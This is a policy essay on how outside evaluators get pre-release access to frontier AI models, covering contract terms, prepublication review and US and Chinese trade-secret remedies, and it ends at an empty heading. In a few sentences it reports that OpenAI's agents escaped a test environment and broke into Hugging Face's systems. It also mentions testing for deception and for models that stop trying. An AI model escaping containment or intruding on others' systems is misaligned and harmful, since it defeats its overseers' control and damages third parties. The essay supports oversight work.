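# Contracts, courts and reputation behind outside access to AI models, and what is missing between the United States and China

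## What does structured access protect, and what does it leave to trust?

Companies that build advanced AI models often let outside organisations examine a model before its public release. A handful of non-profit groups and government institutes do most of this work. They test the company's safeguards and look for dangerous abilities, such as skill at breaking into computer networks or knowledge that would help someone make a biological weapon. Engineering makes part of this possible, because a company can let someone use a model without handing over the model itself. The rest depends on contracts, courts and each side's wish to deal with the other again. There is no public record of a developer in the United States or China offering such access to the other country's government evaluators, and understanding why requires knowing how much of the arrangement relies on engineering and how much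 on trust.

A model of this kind is a very large file of numbers, called weights. The developer produces them by training, in which computers repeatedly adjust the numbers until the model's answers improve. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) puts the cost of training a leading commercial model in the tens of millions of dollars. Copying the finished file costs almost nothing, and anyone who has a copy can run the model without the developer's help or knowledge. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and their models are called open-weight. Others keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model.

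An evaluator is a person or body outside the developer that tests a model or reviews the developer's safety claims. Some evaluators are private, such as the non-profit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), and others are government bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI. Anyone can test a model once it is on sale, but by then the public is already exposed to any danger it poses, and the safeguards on the commercial version may hide what the model can do. Evaluators therefore ask for access before release, known as pre-deployment access.

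### Lending the tool and keeping the file

The usual way to grant that access is structured access, a term from Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022). It lets outsiders use or study a model under set conditions while the developer keeps the weights. Shevlane points out that a model is both a file that people can copy and share and a tool they can use. A developer can let people use the tool without giving them the file. The user sends a question over the internet, and the developer's server runs the model and sends back the answer.

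Shevlane divides the conditions into two groups. Use controls govern who may log in, for what purpose and how often. Modification and reproduction controls stop the user from altering the model or building a copy without the use controls. His main example was GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI opened to approved customers in 2020. OpenAI classed possible uses as safe, forbidden or to be decided case by case, monitored what customers sent, and could block those who broke the rules. A developer that publishes the model file has none of these powers. It cannot take the file back if the model turns out to be dangerous, and it cannot stop recipients from passing it on.

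Shevlane wrote mainly about releasing models to users. He set aside legal methods such as licences, noting only that developers could use them alongside technical ones. Yet he suggested that developers could give deeper access to trustworthy researchers who promise not to share anything that would help someone rebuild the model. No interface can enforce that promise, because the researchers can share what they have learned outside it.

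### What an evaluator can learn at each level

Evaluators can do more with a model when its developer gives them more access to it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into black-box (questions in, answers out), grey-box (a partial view of the model's internal workings) and white-box (a full view).

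At the shallowest level of access, the evaluator sends questions through an interface and reads the answers. This reveals obvious faults and shows roughly what a determined customer could get out of the model. The answers are weak evidence of safety because an evaluator can try only a tiny fraction of the possible questions. If the model declines to explain how to grow a pathogen, the evaluator also cannot tell whether it lacks the knowledge or has learned to refuse.

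Turning the safeguards off removes that ambiguity. The developer supplies a version without the training that makes the model refuse (evaluators call it "helpful-only") and disables the separate filters that screen questions and answers. The evaluator can then estimate the most the model can do and, by running the same tests with the safeguards on, measure how much difference the safeguards make.

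Many current models write out long intermediate reasoning before they answer, which developers usually hide or shorten for customers. An evaluator with the raw text can see whether a model failed a task because it was too hard or because the model stopped trying, and can look for signs of deception. Access to this text has widened quickly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) reported that evaluators rarely if ever received it, and that the existing pilots were short and narrow. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave access to the raw reasoning of their most capable internal models.

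Fine-tuning lets the evaluator train the model further on examples of its own choosing. This can bring out abilities that ordinary questioning misses, and it gives a firmer upper limit on what the model could do if misused. Grey-box access may also include the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next word. One query that returns these probabilities can replace many repeated queries. With enough of them, an evaluator can also work out the model's hidden dimension, a measure of its internal size that developers usually keep secret. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator with full white-box access to a model whose weights were private.

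Employee-like access lets an evaluator examine the company as well as the model. The evaluator works in the developer's offices, reads internal documents, interviews staff and examines the systems that monitor the company's own AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two trials. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That summer METR and Redwood Research, another evaluator, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Even with this access, the investigators could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since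 committed to hosting such evaluators.

The time evaluators get matters as much as the depth of their access. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as suitable for most evaluations. In their January paper, Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators had about a week to test Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, two models Anthropic released in 2025.

### What the developer can still lose

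Even if the interface works perfectly and the weights never leave the server, the evaluator knows that an unreleased product exists, roughly when it is due and how good it is, all of which a competitor would like to know.

The developer's methods are also at risk. Bucknall and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so a hint about a model's design can be worth a lot of money. Leaks can be unintentional, since an evaluator that works for several developers may carry know-how from one to the next without noticing. Employee-like access makes this harder to prevent because people inside an office see and hear things unrelated to their task. But Charnock and colleagues argue in the September paper that a developer has physical control over an office that it lacks over a remote connection, so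 it can supervise visitors and limit what they carry out. They also propose background checks and waiting periods before an evaluator may join a competitor, to reduce the risk from what visitors remember.

The evaluator also learns the model's weaknesses, because finding them is the job. A successful evaluation therefore produces a description of how to get past the safeguards, or of what the model will do without them, which the developer especially wants to keep from circulating.

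The last danger is distillation, in which someone trains one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities. This takes a large number of answers but no access to the weights. Shevlane's remedy is a quota on queries. This helps against customers but suits evaluators badly, because they also need many answers to get statistically meaningful results. Brundage and colleagues list very low query limits among the things that hamper evaluators' work. A developer that lifts the quota for an evaluator is trusting that evaluator not to use the answers to copy the model.

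Charnock and colleagues, writing in January, think evaluators are unlikely to leak and the risks are manageable. That is plausible, but part of the reason is that an evaluator caught leaking would struggle to find another developer willing to give it access. That deterrent does not depend on the interface.

### What the evaluator can lose

Evaluators also have secrets and concerns, which Bucknall and colleagues complain that most work on secure access ignores. They define P as the information a party wants to keep private and R as the information it requires from the other side, with the subscripts M for the model's owner and E for the evaluator. A privacy problem exists when P<sub>M</sub> ∩ R<sub>E</sub> is not empty, meaning that the evaluator needs something the owner wants to hide. If P<sub>E</sub> ∩ R<sub>M</sub> is also not empty, the problem is mutual.

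An evaluator wants to know that the model it tests is the one the public will get. A developer has some incentive to submit a cautious version for testing and release a more useful one. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to Volkswagen, whose cars contained software that recognised an emissions test and changed the car's behaviour. An AI developer would not need such software, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and runs the model itself. Honest developers also cause the same problem by accident. Brundage and colleagues report that providers under heavy load swap in weaker or compressed versions without notice, and that updates in the middle of an evaluation make earlier results useless. Longer evaluations are otherwise better, but they give the model more time to change before release.

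Private tests are the evaluator's main asset. If a model has seen the questions in training, a high score is weak evidence of its ability, so the evaluator wants to keep them from the developer. But the developer wants to check that the evaluator is staying within the agreed limits, and the obvious way is to read its queries. Some developers offer certain customers a service that keeps no record of their queries, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an evaluator could verify this. The makers of ARC-AGI, a well-known reasoning test, responded by keeping one set of problems away from commercial interfaces altogether and using a "semi-private" set for models they can reach only through those interfaces. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers often decline even to promise that they will not train on an evaluator's data.

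Developers who know an evaluator's methods may be able to help improve the evaluation. After an early evaluation by the group that later became METR, Anthropic staff wrote that they could have helped the evaluators find more concerning behaviour if they had known more about the method. Bucknall and colleagues accept the point but would rather give evaluators more information about the model than give developers more information about the tests. Their preference seems right when the tests are reusable, but less clearly so for a one-off investigation.

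Finally, because most access is voluntary, a developer that dislikes an evaluator's terms can end the access and lose nothing. The evaluator has no comparable way to put pressure on the developer.

### Two weeks with the safeguards off

An invented case shows which of these risks structured access protects against and which it leaves to trust. A six-person evaluator in London gets two weeks with a language model due out the following month. The developer supplies a version that does not refuse harmful requests and switches off the filters. The evaluator brings 200 hacking exercises that no one else has seen and runs each 50 times, which yields 10,000 answers.

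The interface handles some risks well. Nobody in London can copy the weights. Only six named accounts work, and they stop working on day fourteen. If one of the six users plans a real break-in with the unguarded model, the developer can find it in the logs and close the account, but the user will already have the model's advice.

Structured access cannot control what the six people say or what the evaluator does with the answers it has collected. The six know that the model exists, when it will appear and which of the exercises it can solve, and one of them may tell a friend at a rival company. The evaluator stores the 10,000 answers on its own disks and can delete them as agreed, lose them or sell them to someone who wants to train a copy of the model. The developer has only the evaluator's word about any of this.

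The interface gives the evaluator almost no protection. The evaluator only sends text to an address, so it cannot tell whether next month's product will have the same weights. Its 200 private exercises are now on the developer's servers, because the model has to receive them to attempt them, and the log that would expose a rogue employee also contains the full test. If the first results look bad on day five, the developer can close all six accounts with the same control it would use to stop a thief.

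Better engineering may solve some of this. A developer could attach a fixed identifier to each version of a model, and a sealed area of a computer chip can, in principle, run a test without either side seeing the other's secrets. Brundage and colleagues mention a trial of such chips with Anthropic and UK AISI, but only on small systems not in commercial use. For now, outside access relies on four other supports.

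The evaluator can sign a nondisclosure agreement (NDA), a contract not to pass on the developer's confidential information. In the London case, the NDA would require the six people to keep quiet and would also cover the stored answers. The developer can ask for prepublication review, the right to read the evaluator's report before it appears and sometimes to block or cut it. This guards against an honest evaluator publishing more than it meant to. Both protections depend on a court that would hear a complaint and could impose a serious penalty, so courts matter even when nobody goes to one. The two sides may also expect repeated dealings, in which each has something to lose by cheating because it hopes to work with the other again.

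None of the four has to favour the developer. An NDA could, for example, bind the developer to keep the exercises out of its training data. But Brundage and colleagues report that the two sides negotiate each contract privately and the terms rarely become public, while evaluators depend on developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for money. An evaluator's wish to be invited back can also influence what it says. METR wrote that its need for strong working relationships with the companies was one reason it let them leave its 2026 assessment silently at any point before they approved the use of their information. In some cases, METR also left out an unflattering claim that it judged neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main conclusions, and it stands by those conclusions.

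## What do developers and evaluators agree in writing?

Most agreements between developers and evaluators are private, but two sources show roughly how they are worded. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from contracts with the outside organisations that test its models before release. METR attaches notes to its reports explaining what the developer could see, cut or block. Between 2023 and late 2026 these terms shifted considerably in METR's favour, though developers kept several ways to withhold findings.

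### What counts as confidential

OpenAI's definition of confidential information covers anything about its business, finances, customers, technology or research that the evaluator receives or comes across during the work. It also covers the terms of the agreement and the evaluator's own "work product", so an evaluator's write-up of an unreleased model's test scores is OpenAI's confidential information. The evaluator must keep all of this secret, protect it with reasonable procedures and use it only for the job.

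The confidentiality duty has the usual exceptions for information that was already public, that the evaluator already had, or that it lawfully received from someone else. Another excerpt seems to come from a separate agreement, since it uses different names for the parties. It also exempts what the evaluator's staff worked out independently, and it ends the duty two years after disclosure, except for trade secrets, which stay confidential as long as they remain trade secrets. An evaluator may also disclose what a law or court order requires, provided it tries to limit the disclosure and lets the other side take part in the proceedings.

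The wording about models matters most. OpenAI treats every "non-public model" and its outputs as confidential, and a model counts as non-public if the company has not released it by the date the evaluator proposes to publish. Evaluators can therefore publish some results once a model is released. But the definition also covers individual versions and snapshots, and the public never gets the version that evaluators most want to test, the one without safeguards. The invented London evaluator could test the commercial product a month later like anyone else and publish the scores. It would still need OpenAI's written approval to publish how the version without safeguards did on the same 200 exercises, and without that result nobody outside can tell how much the safeguards contribute.

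A definition this wide lets the developer stop almost any statement about an unreleased model, even that somebody has tested it. METR started out under terms of that kind. In 2023, when it was still called ARC Evals, it tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. An NDA covered everything, and METR had no right or duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. There was also no formal expectation that its results would influence the decision to release. In OpenAI's case, it could not fine-tune the model and never saw the version that went on sale. METR has since insisted that nobody should call this work an audit. According to *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, METR seems to have had no special access for some time afterwards.

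### What the evaluator may look at

A developer can also prevent an unwelcome finding by writing the contract's scope of work to exclude the area where it would turn up.

Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) gives the developers' own view of scope, since the Forum's members are companies that build advanced models. The Forum says outsiders can check work the developer has already done, test the model with their own methods, or contribute expertise the developer lacks. The developer chooses the mix, timing and depth. In a methodology review, the assessor studies how the developer designed its tests but does not run them. The Forum acknowledges that such a review cannot catch mistakes that appear only when someone runs the tests. It also warns that outsiders may be unable to repeat a developer's tests exactly if those tests rely on company secrets, and acknowledges that the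 field has no technical standards.

METR's review of gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, shows how narrow an evaluator's scope can be. OpenAI ran experiments to test whether a malicious person could train the published model into something dangerous, and METR reviewed the method. OpenAI's guidelines allowed a recommendation only if it would help bring out dangerous abilities or add tests, was relevant to catastrophic risk, and could be carried out within 14 business days with data OpenAI could get. An earlier version also allowed recommendations about safeguards. METR did not assess the model's overall abilities or consider whether OpenAI should publish the weights.

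Within those limits the review had some effect. METR reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had adopted nine of its 17 recommendations. By METR's count, OpenAI carried out five of the six most urgent. In response to one of these, OpenAI reran every model on a corrected version of a biology test that had overstated their performance. OpenAI's reason for the narrow scope is also reasonable, because few organisations outside the large developers have the equipment and skill to run such experiments. But METR was not commissioned to say whether the model should be released, which is the question most people would have wanted an outsider to answer.

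### Approval before publication

Under the contract excerpts OpenAI published, an evaluator may use its results for research or academic publication if the use is not commercial, discloses no confidential information, and has OpenAI's written approval in advance. The clause as printed sets no deadline for OpenAI's decision and lists no grounds for refusal, so it would allow OpenAI to block a whole report. OpenAI says it reviews reports for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and that no payment to an assessor depends on the result.

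In practice, OpenAI's cuts seem to have been small. Lucas Sato, who works at METR, listed what OpenAI's review had removed from METR's report on GPT-5, including some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, extra detail about a checklist of assurances, and some context about an interim report. He said that none of the cuts affected METR's conclusions or tone, and that review was reasonable for a public document that did not claim to be formal oversight.

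The review of the gpt-oss report removed one substantive passage. METR had asked OpenAI for clear criteria by which it would class a model as highly dangerous. This was the one urgent recommendation that METR counted as only partly met, because OpenAI said it had registered thresholds internally but did not share them. In discussing OpenAI's response, METR had compared the published research paper with an earlier draft. OpenAI asked METR to remove the comparison because it regards unpublished drafts as confidential. That is a normal rule, but the cut removed evidence about the urgent recommendation that OpenAI had done least to meet, and readers would not have known this without METR's footnote. METR says the cut did not alter its conclusions.

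By June 2026 METR described the arrangement more bluntly. Its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, opens with a note that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text. METR said it had an informal understanding with the company that the review would check for confidential material and leave conclusions about safety alone. The review led to no changes in METR's conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that rested on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to rely on the evaluation as robust oversight.

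The written agreement allowed OpenAI to suppress a conclusion, but the unwritten understanding was that it would not. Nothing on record suggests that OpenAI broke that understanding, but METR had not yet given it much reason to, since METR judged that the model did not reach OpenAI's critical threshold for AI self-improvement. Such an understanding is really tested when an evaluator wants to publish something that would hurt the company, and the evaluator could not then ask a court to enforce it.

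### Redaction, notice and withdrawal

METR's agreements for the *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 gave the companies no right to approve the public text. METR first wrote a private report for each company. Each company then approved which non-public information about itself METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. A week before publication, METR sent the companies a draft, which it described as a notice, and made only minor edits for accuracy or to add information.

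A developer with a right to redact has less power than one with a right to approve, because the rest of the report is still published. But the redaction right in this pilot was broad. Companies could remove any non-public information about themselves, or have METR present it without naming them. METR told readers about a redaction only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it admits was a subjective call. It also says that a number of interesting supporting details were redacted without mention.

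The silent exit that METR offered participants was the most powerful of the clauses, because a company that leaves takes all its evidence with it. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI stayed to the end, but if a fifth company had joined and then dropped out after seeing its private report, the terms would have prevented readers from finding out. The clause was still useful, because a company that can leave quietly has less to fear from joining, and METR was asking four competitors to submit to something none of them had done before.

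### The bargaining of October 2026

Pressure on these terms increased after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". A few days later OpenAI said evaluators should have "editorial independence". More than 200 researchers signed a public letter setting out evaluators' minimum conditions, including independent control of findings and protection from retaliation.

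Reuters reported in October, citing two people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October. The companies feared that evaluators working inside their offices would carry secrets to competitors. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Reuters also saw a contract, of a kind already in use, that bars an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Technology companies commonly impose such terms on the firms they work with, but the terms are contentious here because the information a developer considers its most valuable property may also be what an evaluator needs to explain a risk.

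Both companies disputed this account. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators while the two sides established a working relationship. OpenAI said that it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports, that it redacts confidential information as standard practice, and that evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions.

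These replies are narrower than they sound. Anthropic's use of "all" allows that some discussions did fit the description, and its reply covered only current conversations. One of Reuters' sources said that Anthropic's position had shifted by 8 October. OpenAI's reply concerned what it was seeking at the time, and in June its staff had still required approval of METR's text. Both the anonymous account of early October and the companies' claim that they had since moved are therefore credible.

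On 14 October METR published its own proposals. It said developers should allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. It also said evaluators who run experiments on unreleased models should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying the same questions.

Anthropic announced its terms the next day. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive, and that evaluators should therefore see the material and report reasoned conclusions about it. Evaluators should not hold equity in the company they examine. As Reuters described the scheme, it has three tiers:

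| Tier | What the evaluator sees | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| One | What a narrowly scoped investigation needs | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Two | More information | Its report without approval, subject to redactions that it may publicly challenge |
| Three | Roughly what an employee sees | Much the same as in tier two |

The biosecurity non-profit SecureBio started in tier one, where it is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. METR started in tier three, where six of its staff received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions,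 and METR can question them in public as long as it does not reveal the redacted content.

This is a large change from 2023, when METR had no right to tell anyone anything. It can now publish a critical finding against the company's wishes and complain openly about a cut. But a new evaluator in the first tier works under much the same approval clause that OpenAI published in 2025. Anthropic set the tiers and decides who moves up.

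### OpenAI's terms of November

A month later OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* covers topics such as dispute resolution, cooling-off periods and the use of conversations with employees. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. The other three work more like outside examiners, and their published terms are more detailed than any earlier set.

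Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site review of the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour. Transluce may ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how that affected its conclusions. Developers can influence an assessment by limiting its scope, and this clause makes that influence visible. OpenAI also approves each staff member Transluce sends, and may ask for intellectual property and other non-public information to be redacted.

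Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it may not publish any results about such models, a stricter limit than redaction. The public will therefore hear only about products already on sale, which defeats much of the purpose of early access. The agreement partly makes up for this by sending the complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board that Transluce describes as independent. Transluce can also take disputes to the committee.

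Apollo Research, whose team of six will spend four months at OpenAI, faces limits on what it can publish. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reproduces Apollo's summary of the terms. Apollo may not publish information drawn from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it by other means. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this permission "meta-transparency" and considers it essential to the deal.

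The rule about conversations is defensible because an employee may be mistaken or repeating gossip, but it also gives OpenAI a say over one of the few sources of information it does not select. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo must also involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts it but is not on an approved list. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, objected that staff are the people who tell outsiders what they have missed, and that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to others, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

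METR's agreement with OpenAI is also less expansive than METR's October proposal, as OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote quoted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model learns from scores on its attempts, and will set its own priorities within that run. Mother Jones concluded that no investigation is truly independent when the company has the final say over so much of it. Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had done this voluntarily and with credible partners, but thought the terms plainly broke Sam Altman's September promise of employee-like access. Transluce confirms that its own access is not comparable to an employee's.

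OpenAI is right that there is no binding standard, but the AI Evaluator Forum has a voluntary one, AEF-1. It covers the independence, access and transparency of third-party evaluations, and METR staff contributed to it, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025). Transluce will use it to document the conditions under which it worked. A common format would let readers compare engagements, which is hard while each evaluator describes its terms in its own way. But a developer that dislikes the standard can decline to sign up to it.

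### Who edits the examination?

Evaluators accept that developers have good reason to read a report before it is published. An evaluator knows a lot about dangerous abilities but much less about what would be valuable to a rival developer, so it may accidentally reveal a secret by printing a chart or an excerpt of model reasoning. METR considers review to prevent such leaks very reasonable, and points out that it lets developers share technical details they would otherwise keep to themselves.

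METR (2026) sorts what it knows into six levels of confidentiality, from public to internally siloed, mainly to prevent leaks in conversation and through its computer systems. In August 2026 METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys, which was for models already public, and had later probed its public-facing systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. Incidents like these justify limits on what an evaluator takes away, but developers should not use them as a reason to edit what it writes, because review before publication does not prevent theft.

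The objection to review is that it lets developers edit evaluations of their own models. Developers have a legitimate interest in protecting secrets and an equally strong interest in looking safe, and outsiders cannot tell which of the two led to a particular cut. That doubt is hard to dismiss when OpenAI's communications staff take part in a confidentiality review, as they did for GPT-5.6 Sol.

This power can influence evaluators even when no one uses it. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know they give something up for their privileged access. The report that METR and Redwood Research wrote on the Hugging Face attack gives some evidence of this. OpenAI redacted non-public information from it, and the two groups also edited its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They say that nothing else important to their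 conclusions was left out, and they stand by their findings. They also say that they did not want to deter developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. Because no clause required this restraint, rewriting the clauses would not remove it.

Most of these agreements have settled on notice of redaction as a compromise, which was first seriously tested in November 2026. METR spent about 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This work was separate from the employee-like access announced in October, and its looser terms let Anthropic redact any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by stating that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could freely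 share its highest-level conclusions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

The notice was useful because it showed readers that only part of the evidence had been published, and roughly which part. The redactions did not protect Anthropic from criticism. METR estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR had compared the public version of that risk report with a private one, and according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, it concluded that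 the public version understated the acceleration. The 2023 terms did not require any of this to be published.

But no reader can check the estimate. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, conceded this in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He defended the redactions, saying that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worry METR. The argument is convenient for Anthropic and may well be correct, but an outsider would need the redacted evidence to judge it. Checking would have been especially useful because METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very unsure how to put it together.

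A notice of redaction covers only what the evaluator saw and had to remove. It does not cover documents the developer never showed, unless the evaluator also has the right to report refused requests, as Transluce does. Nor does it cover sentences the evaluator decided not to write. Some redactions are hard to describe without revealing the secret, as METR found in November. A report can also be impossible to check even if it has no redactions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, from May 2026, had no redactions that Anthropic had asked METR to comment on, but it relied substantially on non-public evidence.

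Notice therefore addresses the concern about concealment much better than the concern about control. A developer that redacts heavily must now do so publicly, with some harm to its reputation, but it still decides what the public can verify. A third party with no stake in the company could partly make up for this by reading the unredacted version. Transluce's agreement comes closest, since the Safety and Security Committee receives a full copy, but the committee's members sit on the board of the foundation behind OpenAI.

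## What can a court do about a broken agreement, at home and across the US–China border?

If an evaluator breaks an access agreement, the developer can ask a court to order it to stop, to pay damages, or both. The claim may rest on the contract or on trade-secret law, and often rests on both. These remedies work well against companies that have assets and products to sell. They are less effective against a small non-profit, and less effective still when one side is in the United States and the other is in China.

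### An order to stop and a bill for the loss

Suppose the invented London evaluator had worked for a Californian developer and agreed to settle disputes in California. On a Friday, the developer learns that one of the evaluator's six staff plans to post extracts from the unreleased model's answers over the weekend. A judge can issue a temporary order against this within a day or two, before hearing the whole case. The developer has to show that it will probably win and that money could not repair the harm. Leaks of secrets fit the second requirement well, because publication cannot be undone. Anyone who defies the order is in contempt of court and risks a fine or prison.

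The order does little once the extracts are online, because the judge can make the employee take the page down but cannot make competitors forget what they read. If the leak happens over dinner, the developer gets no warning and may find out only when a rival's next model uses a familiar technique.

The remaining remedy is damages, which are meant to put the developer where it would have been if the evaluator had kept its word. The developer has to prove what it lost and that the breach caused the loss, which is hard when a rival can claim it had the same idea independently. Even a developer that proves both may collect almost nothing, because a non-profit that lives on grants could not pay for a serious leak of the methods behind a leading model and would close. The two sides could write a fixed penalty into the contract, but US courts refuse to enforce a sum that looks like a punishment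 instead of an honest estimate of the loss, and the evaluator still would not have the money.

Damages deter carelessness fairly well because an evaluator fears having to close. They are much weaker as compensation, and a developer deciding whether to open an unreleased model to an evaluator has to worry about both deterrence and compensation.

### Why a trusted evaluator still has to sign

Trade-secret law helps with part of this problem because it covers people who never signed anything. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets the owner of a secret sue in federal court. Mondaq's *Courts Expand The DTSA’s Reach To Foreign Trade Secret Misappropriation* explains that Congress had made the theft of trade secrets a federal crime in 1996 but had given victims no general right to sue. Under the 2016 Act, a court can forbid the use or disclosure of a secret and award the owner its losses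 plus any further profit the wrongdoer made. If the wrongdoer acted wilfully and maliciously, the court can add up to twice that amount. In the London case, the friend at a rival company has signed no NDA, but if he knows that the information came from a broken promise and his employer uses it anyway, the developer can sue the employer, which probably does have money.

Information counts as a trade secret under the Act only if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because others do not know it. An NDA is one of those measures. A developer that showed its unreleased model to outsiders without one would weaken its claim against the London evaluator and also against a thief who broke into its servers a year later, because the thief's lawyers could cite that disclosure to argue that the company had never treated the information as secret.

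A developer therefore has reason to require a signed agreement even from an evaluator it trusts completely. The same reason explains why OpenAI's two-year limit on confidentiality has an exception for trade secrets.

China's rules are similar. The Anti-Unfair Competition Law protects technical and business information if the public does not know it, it has commercial value, and its owner has taken appropriate measures to keep it confidential. A 2020 interpretation by the Supreme People's Court lists confidentiality agreements among those measures. In serious cases of malicious infringement, a Chinese court can award up to five times the loss, a higher multiple than US law allows.

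Evaluators can use these laws too. Their private test questions could plausibly qualify as trade secrets, provided the evaluators guard them and make the developer promise to do the same. It would be hard to prove that a developer had trained on the questions, because the evidence would be on the developer's own servers.

Neither claim covers everything a developer would like to keep secret. Under US law, anyone may work out a secret independently or by studying a product on sale, so a developer cannot use the Act to suppress a weakness that any customer can find. The Act also protects a person who discloses a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. An evaluator who finds evidence of a crime can therefore take it to the authorities in confidence, but this protection does not cover publishing it.

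### Publishing without permission

If an evaluator skips the agreed review and publishes a report that turns out to contain no secrets, the closest American precedent suggests that a court could still act. Frank Snepp, a former Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) officer, had promised when he joined in 1968 not to publish anything about the Agency without its approval. He then published a book on its work in South Vietnam without submitting the manuscript. The book contained only unclassified information, but in *Snepp v. United States* (1980) the U.S. Supreme Court held that he had breached a duty of trust and awarded the government everything he earned from the book.

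An appeals court had found the breach but refused to award the government the profits. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, relying on undisputed evidence that an agent who skips review impairs the CIA's ability to do its work. The Court reasoned that an officer who decides for himself what is harmless may be wrong, because he cannot see everything the Agency sees. The same argument applies to an evaluator judging what would help a developer's rivals.

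The Snepp precedent would probably apply only in part to a private evaluator. Snepp had been an employee in a position of special trust at an intelligence service. A court might well find that METR's staff with desks at Anthropic owe a similar duty, but a remote evaluator looks more like an ordinary contractor. The remedy also fits badly, because the court took Snepp's earnings, and an evaluator that posts a free report has no earnings from it to take. A developer that could show neither a leaked secret nor a loss might win its case but receive only a token sum.

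Snepp also has many critics. An encyclopedia entry on the case, *Snepp v. United States 444 U.S. 507 (1980)*, faults the justices for not confronting the free-speech question directly. Just Security's *Prepublication Review and the Quicksand Foundation of Snepp* describes the US government's current review system as arbitrary and says it restricts the speech of millions and discourages much of it. A developer's review is far smaller in scale, but the case still gives evaluators good reason to settle the limits of review in writing before starting work.

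### Legal threats and honest research

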